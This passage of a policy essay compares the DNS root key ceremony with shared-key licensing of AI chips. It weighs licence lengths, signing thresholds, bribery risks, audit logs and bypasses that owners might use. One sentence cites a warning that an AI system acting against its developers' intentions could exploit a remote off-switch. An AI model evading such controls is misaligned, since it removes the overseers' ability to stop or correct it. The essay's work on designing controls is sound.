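Using the root key takes seven people in four separate roles, and the DNSSEC Practice Statement (DPS) bars auditors from sharing control of the key. A compute scheme could likewise use different people to approve licences, run the signing equipment and audit the results, none of them employed by the chips' owner.

Separating roles inside one organisation would not be enough, because management could give everyone the same instruction. The chip manufacturer also needs oversight, because in Petrie's 2024 design it could install firmware that lacks the lock.

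Using the key in public also makes sense for compute. According to ICANN's *The Key to the Internet and Key Ceremonies* (2023), the recordings and live broadcasts are meant to show that the key served no other purpose. They can't rule out a signature made secretly between ceremonies, which a resolver would accept like any other. For compute, *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) recommends entering every licence in a tamper-evident log that independent auditors can inspect. Chips could also reject licences signed in secret if, as Buterin suggested, they required cryptographic proof that the signatures had appeared on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain together.

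Outside holders should not all change at once. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 56* records that in February 2025 PTI replaced two of El Segundo's crypto officers at a ceremony that also signed a quarter's keys, so the newcomers joined five existing officers. But over sixteen years, departures from the root's panels were clustered, because crypto officers have no fixed term. A compute scheme could give seven holders nonrenewable seven-year terms, with one ending each year. Someone who took over the appointments would then need three years to place three people and five years to place five, unless they could force others to resign.

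The root key's recovery cards and working cards are held by different people, and the recovery cards are kept away from the vault. Compute keys need a similar backup, because the chips could stop working permanently if the signers lost too many keys. But if one organisation could open the backup alone, it could bypass the threshold of signers.

PTI rehearses parts of its recovery plan, for example by testing the share holders' cards, but it has apparently never restored the root key from the backup. It also had to abandon a new root key after learning that its HSMs couldn't transfer keys to another manufacturer's devices. A compute scheme could look for such problems early by letting a small test cluster run out of licences once a year, then restarting it with only the backup keys.

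### Judging a job is harder than checking a hash

People at a root ceremony can check whether the hash that Verisign's representative reads out matches the one on the screen. A keyholder for AI compute would have no similar way to check whether a company plans to use its cluster for drug research or for a coup. Petrie and colleagues noted that malicious intent is "not a technical property observable on-chip".

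Software can identify some kinds of work. Ansari cites classifiers that recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs, from signs such as power use and network traffic. Nobody had systematically tested them against an owner who was disguising the work. Even a perfect classifier of this kind would show only that a model was training, and the holders would still have to find out why.

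They would therefore need investigators and access to the developer's plans, and would depend on whoever briefs them. The root's officers also rely on other people's review of the signing software, but anyone can download that software and inspect it. AI developers would keep most of the evidence about their plans confidential.

Buterin's all-or-nothing signatures would make the holders' decision easier, because they would only have to judge whether the world faced an emergency. In normal weeks, signing would be almost as mechanical as it is at the root. It would also be hard to exempt anyone, which matters because Buterin thought militaries were the most likely source of an AI catastrophe and expected governments to exempt their own from ordinary rules. The drawback is that the holders couldn't stop one company without stopping its competitors and every service that runs on their chips,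 so they would hesitate even if someone were using a single cluster to seize power.

Licences for individual clusters allow a more precise response, but they let the holders favour one company over another. As a compromise, the holders could confirm a short list of facts, such as whether inspectors got into the building that month and whether the legally responsible people still ran it. These checks would miss a plot by the legally responsible people if they let the inspectors in.

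### Quarterly meetings and daily licences

PTI can prepare a quarter's signatures in one afternoon because the root's keys change slowly. But in Petrie's off-switch design, AI chips would need licences so often that a computer would have to sign them.

The DNS deals with a similar problem by using two keys. The holders of a compute key could do the same, occasionally using a master key to certify a working key for a limited time. A server would sign the daily licences with the working key. But this would also reproduce a weakness of the root, whose crypto officers never see the zone that Verisign signs. Someone who captured the licensing server could approve anything until the working key's certificate expired.

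The damage could last longer than that, because in Petrie's design every valid licence adds to the allowance stored in the chip. A captured server could load months of running time in its final hour. To prevent this, the chips would need a cap on the allowance they store.

Some decisions are rare enough to be made at a ceremony. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes "model locking", in which chips encrypt a model's weights during training and an oversight body must supply a key before anyone can use them outside an authorised environment. It mentions that decryption could require several parties. A developer might request decryption only a few times a year, so the key holders could meet in person and take weeks to decide. But researchers could still test the model inside the authorised environment, and a developer trying to seize power might not need to take it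 anywhere else.

### Misuse that nobody outside can see

To profit from a stolen root key, a forger has to send false signatures to a victim. The victim's resolver then receives data that only the KSK could have signed, and a saved copy proves the misuse. This protection is incomplete because few people look for such data. By contrast, a cluster used to plan a coup or analyse citizens' messages need not send out anything that shows what its licence was used for.

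The chips would have to create the evidence themselves. Petrie and Aarne described hardware that takes snapshots of a chip's memory at random moments and stores their hashes. In an audit, the developer would have to produce snapshots that match the hashes, along with the code and data that explain how one snapshot led to the next. They estimated that a log of a chip's instructions would grow by about 10 kilobytes a second. Someone can read through a root ceremony's logs in an evening, but the logs from 100,000 chips would grow by a gigabyte a second, or nearly eight petabytes a quarter.

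Petrie and Aarne expected manual audits to take skilled engineers a lot of time, because an owner could design a forbidden job to look harmless. They suggested that an AI model could help with the audits. They also suggested keeping the logs at the data centre unless there was an incident, like an aircraft's flight recorder. That would protect trade secrets, but the party under suspicion would hold the evidence.

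A simpler check, which Petrie and colleagues call compute accounting, is to add up the work. The owner shows verified receipts for every job, and the total has to match the data centre's capacity. A gap would suggest a hidden job, without anyone having to read the whole log. Accounting can't reveal that a declared job has a secret purpose.

Ansari argued that chip controls should aim to make tampering evident rather than impossible, as international nuclear inspections do. PTI takes a similar approach with the root key. This approach is reasonable for a treaty because the other states can respond to cheating. In a simple model by Aarne and Petrie, the first state to cheat benefits from cheating only if it has more than a 74% chance of winning the race that follows. They assumed that winning was worth 1.5 times as much as keeping the agreement, and that a race had a 10% chance of ending in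 catastrophe. Quick detection helps keep the cheating state's chance of winning below 74%.

Evidence of a coup is much less useful if the people who would have acted on it are already in prison. Compute keys would therefore have to prevent more misuse than the root's cards do, and rely less on exposing it afterwards.

### Bribes, threats and a hostile operator

The holders of a compute key would control something of great value to one company. In early 2024, Sastry and colleagues estimated that renting an Nvidia H100 cost about $5.60 an hour. At that rate, 100,000 of them cost $13 million a day. An owner facing a shutdown could pay three holders $4 million each and recover the money within a day. The DPS's assumption that 5% of people are dishonest, which may be pessimistic for the root, would be dangerously low for compute keys.

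Independent holders would also be harder to find. A question in CircleID's article contrasts the Internet's largely academic and technical community with the "corporate and proprietary" world of AI. Many people who understand frontier models have worked for the companies that make them, and some own shares. PTI confirms its candidates' previous jobs and checks their criminal and financial records. Whoever ran a compute scheme would also need to check whether a past job, an investment or a family tie to an official gave a candidate a reason to favour someone.

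PTI publishes its volunteers' names, so their colleagues can hold them to account. If the names of compute key holders were published, a kidnapper could use them to choose targets. Secrecy would be worse, because nobody outside could tell if a government had replaced the holders with its own people. It would be safer to publish the names and spread the holders widely enough that threatening one or two achieved nothing. They should also avoid meeting in one building, where the local police could detain them all.

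The operator of the root chooses the volunteers, helps write the rules and can open the volunteers' boxes in an emergency. The committee that maintains the DPS decides alone whether an amendment is important enough to announce beforehand, and changes take effect as soon as PTI publishes them. People tolerate these powers because they mainly fear an outage, and PTI would gain little by misusing the key.

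If a government ran the licensing body for AI chips and then tried to seize power, its licensing powers would give it control of the chips. Different organisations should therefore appoint the key holders, and changing the rules should need as many signatures as issuing a licence. It may be hard to get anyone to agree to this. Petrie and colleagues saw little guarantee that people with the power to set rules for chips would "tie their own hands".

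### One cluster on the DNS timetable

Suppose a company owns a cluster of 100,000 H100s, and a licensing body signs licences for it the way PTI signs Verisign's keys. Seven outside holders keep smartcards in the licensing body's vault, and any three can activate the HSM that signs the licences. Each quarter has nine ten-day slots, and each slot has its own licence, which lasts 21 days. The chips contain a clock that the owner can't turn back. Without one, licences would have to limit the number of operations instead of the time, and the owner could save up running time by leaving the chips idle.

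IANA's *DNSSEC Information* gives 12 August 2026 as the date for signing the root's keys for October to December. If the holders signed the cluster's licences that day, the last would expire on 10 January 2027. Suppose they learn on 13 August that the owner is using the cluster to prepare a coup, and all seven refuse to sign again.

The owner already has the licences, so the cluster runs for another 150 days. If the chips operate at 30% of their peak speed, as Sastry and colleagues assumed in a similar calculation, they could do about 19 training runs the size of the one for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023. They could also spend the whole time running a model the owner already has.

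Under the DNS rules, the next ceremony would fall between 14 October and 29 November. If the holders discovered the plot only then and refused immediately, the cluster would still have 42 to 88 days left.

It would not necessarily stop on 10 January either. Under emergency rules like the root's, the licensing body could drill open three deposit boxes, use the cards inside and sign another quarter's licences without the holders.

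### Shorter licences and a higher threshold

The easiest improvement would be to hold licences back, as PTI did with its signatures in 2020. If the licensing body released each licence only at the start of its slot, the cluster could run for at most 21 days after the releases stopped. But the licensing body would decide when to stop releasing licences, and it could ignore the holders. To have that power themselves, the holders would need to sign more often.

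The table shows how often the cluster would shut down by accident if the holders signed every week and each was independently available 80% of the time. An accidental shutdown happens when too few holders can sign before the last licence expires.

| Each licence lasts | Longest run after holders stop signing | Accidental shutdowns with 3 of 7 | With 5 of 7 | With 8 of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 7 days | Once in 4 years | 6 or 7 a year | Once in 5 years |
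| 14 days | 14 days | Almost never | Once a year | Almost never |
| 21 days | 21 days | Almost never | Once in 7 years | Almost never |

Shutdowns would be more common in practice, because someone who is ill one week is often ill the next. Each day without the cluster would cost the owner about $13 million at the 2024 rental price. Volunteers also could not fly in for every weekly signing, so they would have to sign remotely, without a room full of witnesses.

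Raising the threshold from three of seven holders to five would force a corrupt owner to win over two more people. It would also let any three holders stop the cluster, including three who wanted money to restart it. With a panel of fifteen and a threshold of eight, approving or blocking a licence would take eight people, and accidental shutdowns would be about as rare as with three of seven. But there would be fifteen people to recruit, screen and protect, and Aarne and Petrie expected larger groups to take longer to agree on changes to the rules.

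Even a one-week licence may last long enough for a coup. If licences lasted one day and eight of fifteen holders had to sign each new one, there would be about three accidental shutdowns every two years. A holder who was available 80% of the time would sign on almost 300 days a year. That would be a job rather than volunteer work, and whoever paid the salaries would have some influence over the holders.

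### Moving the keys and ending the bypass

If the cluster's licensing body kept the whole key in an HSM, as PTI does, anyone who broke the device's protection could sign without the holders. Each holder could instead keep a separate private key in a device at home or at work, and the chips would count the signatures. The licensing body would then have no complete key to seize.

With seven holders and a threshold of three or five, having at most two live in any one country would prevent a single government from compelling enough of them to approve or block a licence. The seven would have to live in at least four countries.

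This arrangement has several drawbacks. Someone would have to guard seven places, and nobody would be in the room to notice a threat. Under a five-of-seven rule, losing three devices would permanently stop the cluster unless there was a backup. Replacing a holder would also be awkward, because Petrie's off-switch design fixes the public keys in the circuits. A departing holder would have to hand over the old device, and the others would have to trust that nobody had copied its key.

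The emergency rule needs the biggest change, because the root's version doesn't distinguish between holders who can't come and holders who refuse. The rule for the cluster could be that it gets no licence without the holders' signatures, so the licensing body couldn't get around a refusal. But then a pandemic or network failure that kept the holders from signing could stop every service on the cluster, and an enemy could cause the same damage by attacking the holders. Sastry and colleagues warned that hackers, or an AI system acting against its developers' intentions, might exploit a remote off-switch.

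Permanent basic rules that always allowed small jobs could limit the harm, but Petrie and colleagues pointed out that it would be hard to make owners update the rules, so a loophole might last as long as the chips.

A standby panel would be easier to set up. Its members, who would be separate from the holders, could extend the licences for a week if the holders didn't answer. They should not be able to do this once enough holders had refused. The chips couldn't enforce this condition, because the owner controls which messages reach them and could withhold the refusals. The standby members would have to check a public log for refusals before signing, so the rule would depend on their honesty. This is still better than letting the licensing body open the boxes, because the standby members would not work for that body.

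### Does the analogy mislead?

The most serious problem with the comparison is that states may have reasons to refuse that crypto officers don't. No crypto officer gains anything if the root goes unsigned, but a state that blocked licences for AI chips could weaken a rival. Aarne and Petrie described a particularly bad case in which a state bypasses the lock on its own chips and then refuses to sign for anyone else's. The ceremony's rules for absent volunteers are little help against a key holder who benefits from the shutdown.

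The owner of the chips also has no counterpart in the DNS. PTI keeps the root key in its own guarded rooms, but the locked chips would be in the AI company's buildings. *5 Plan A Scenarios*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that someone with physical access might disable the controls and be hard to catch from the other side of the world, and that the chips already in use would remain a problem.

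The operator of a resolver can also turn off DNSSEC validation at any time. Few do so to get around a signature, because they would lose protection and gain almost nothing. An AI company could gain a great deal by getting around its licence. Hardly anyone has tried to get around the root key in sixteen years, so its record is little evidence of how a lock on AI compute would perform when its owner badly wanted to break it.

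These objections rule out the ceremony as a model for who should have authority over AI chips, but it is still a useful guide to the practical work of sharing a key. The stuck safe, the supplier that left the market and the cancelled flights had nothing to do with what the root key signs, and the holders of a compute key would face similar problems. Ansari listed key management and unresponsive signers among the open questions, and PTI has published sixteen years of scripts and several emergency plans on these matters.

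The locks on nuclear weapons are a weaker precedent in this respect. Governments keep most of the details secret, and the people who hold the codes serve in one chain of command. The locks are evidence that a machine can require two people to act, but not of what happens when the keyholders are foreign volunteers who can refuse.

Rejecting shared keys altogether also has a drawback. Sastry and colleagues observed in 2024 that control of computing was fairly widely spread, and a central off-switch could concentrate it. If no such switch exists, it may be best not to build one. But a government could require off-switches for another reason, such as stopping smuggled chips from working, and keep the only key. Dividing that key among independent holders would reduce the government's power over the chips, even if the holders were slow and some of them took bribes.
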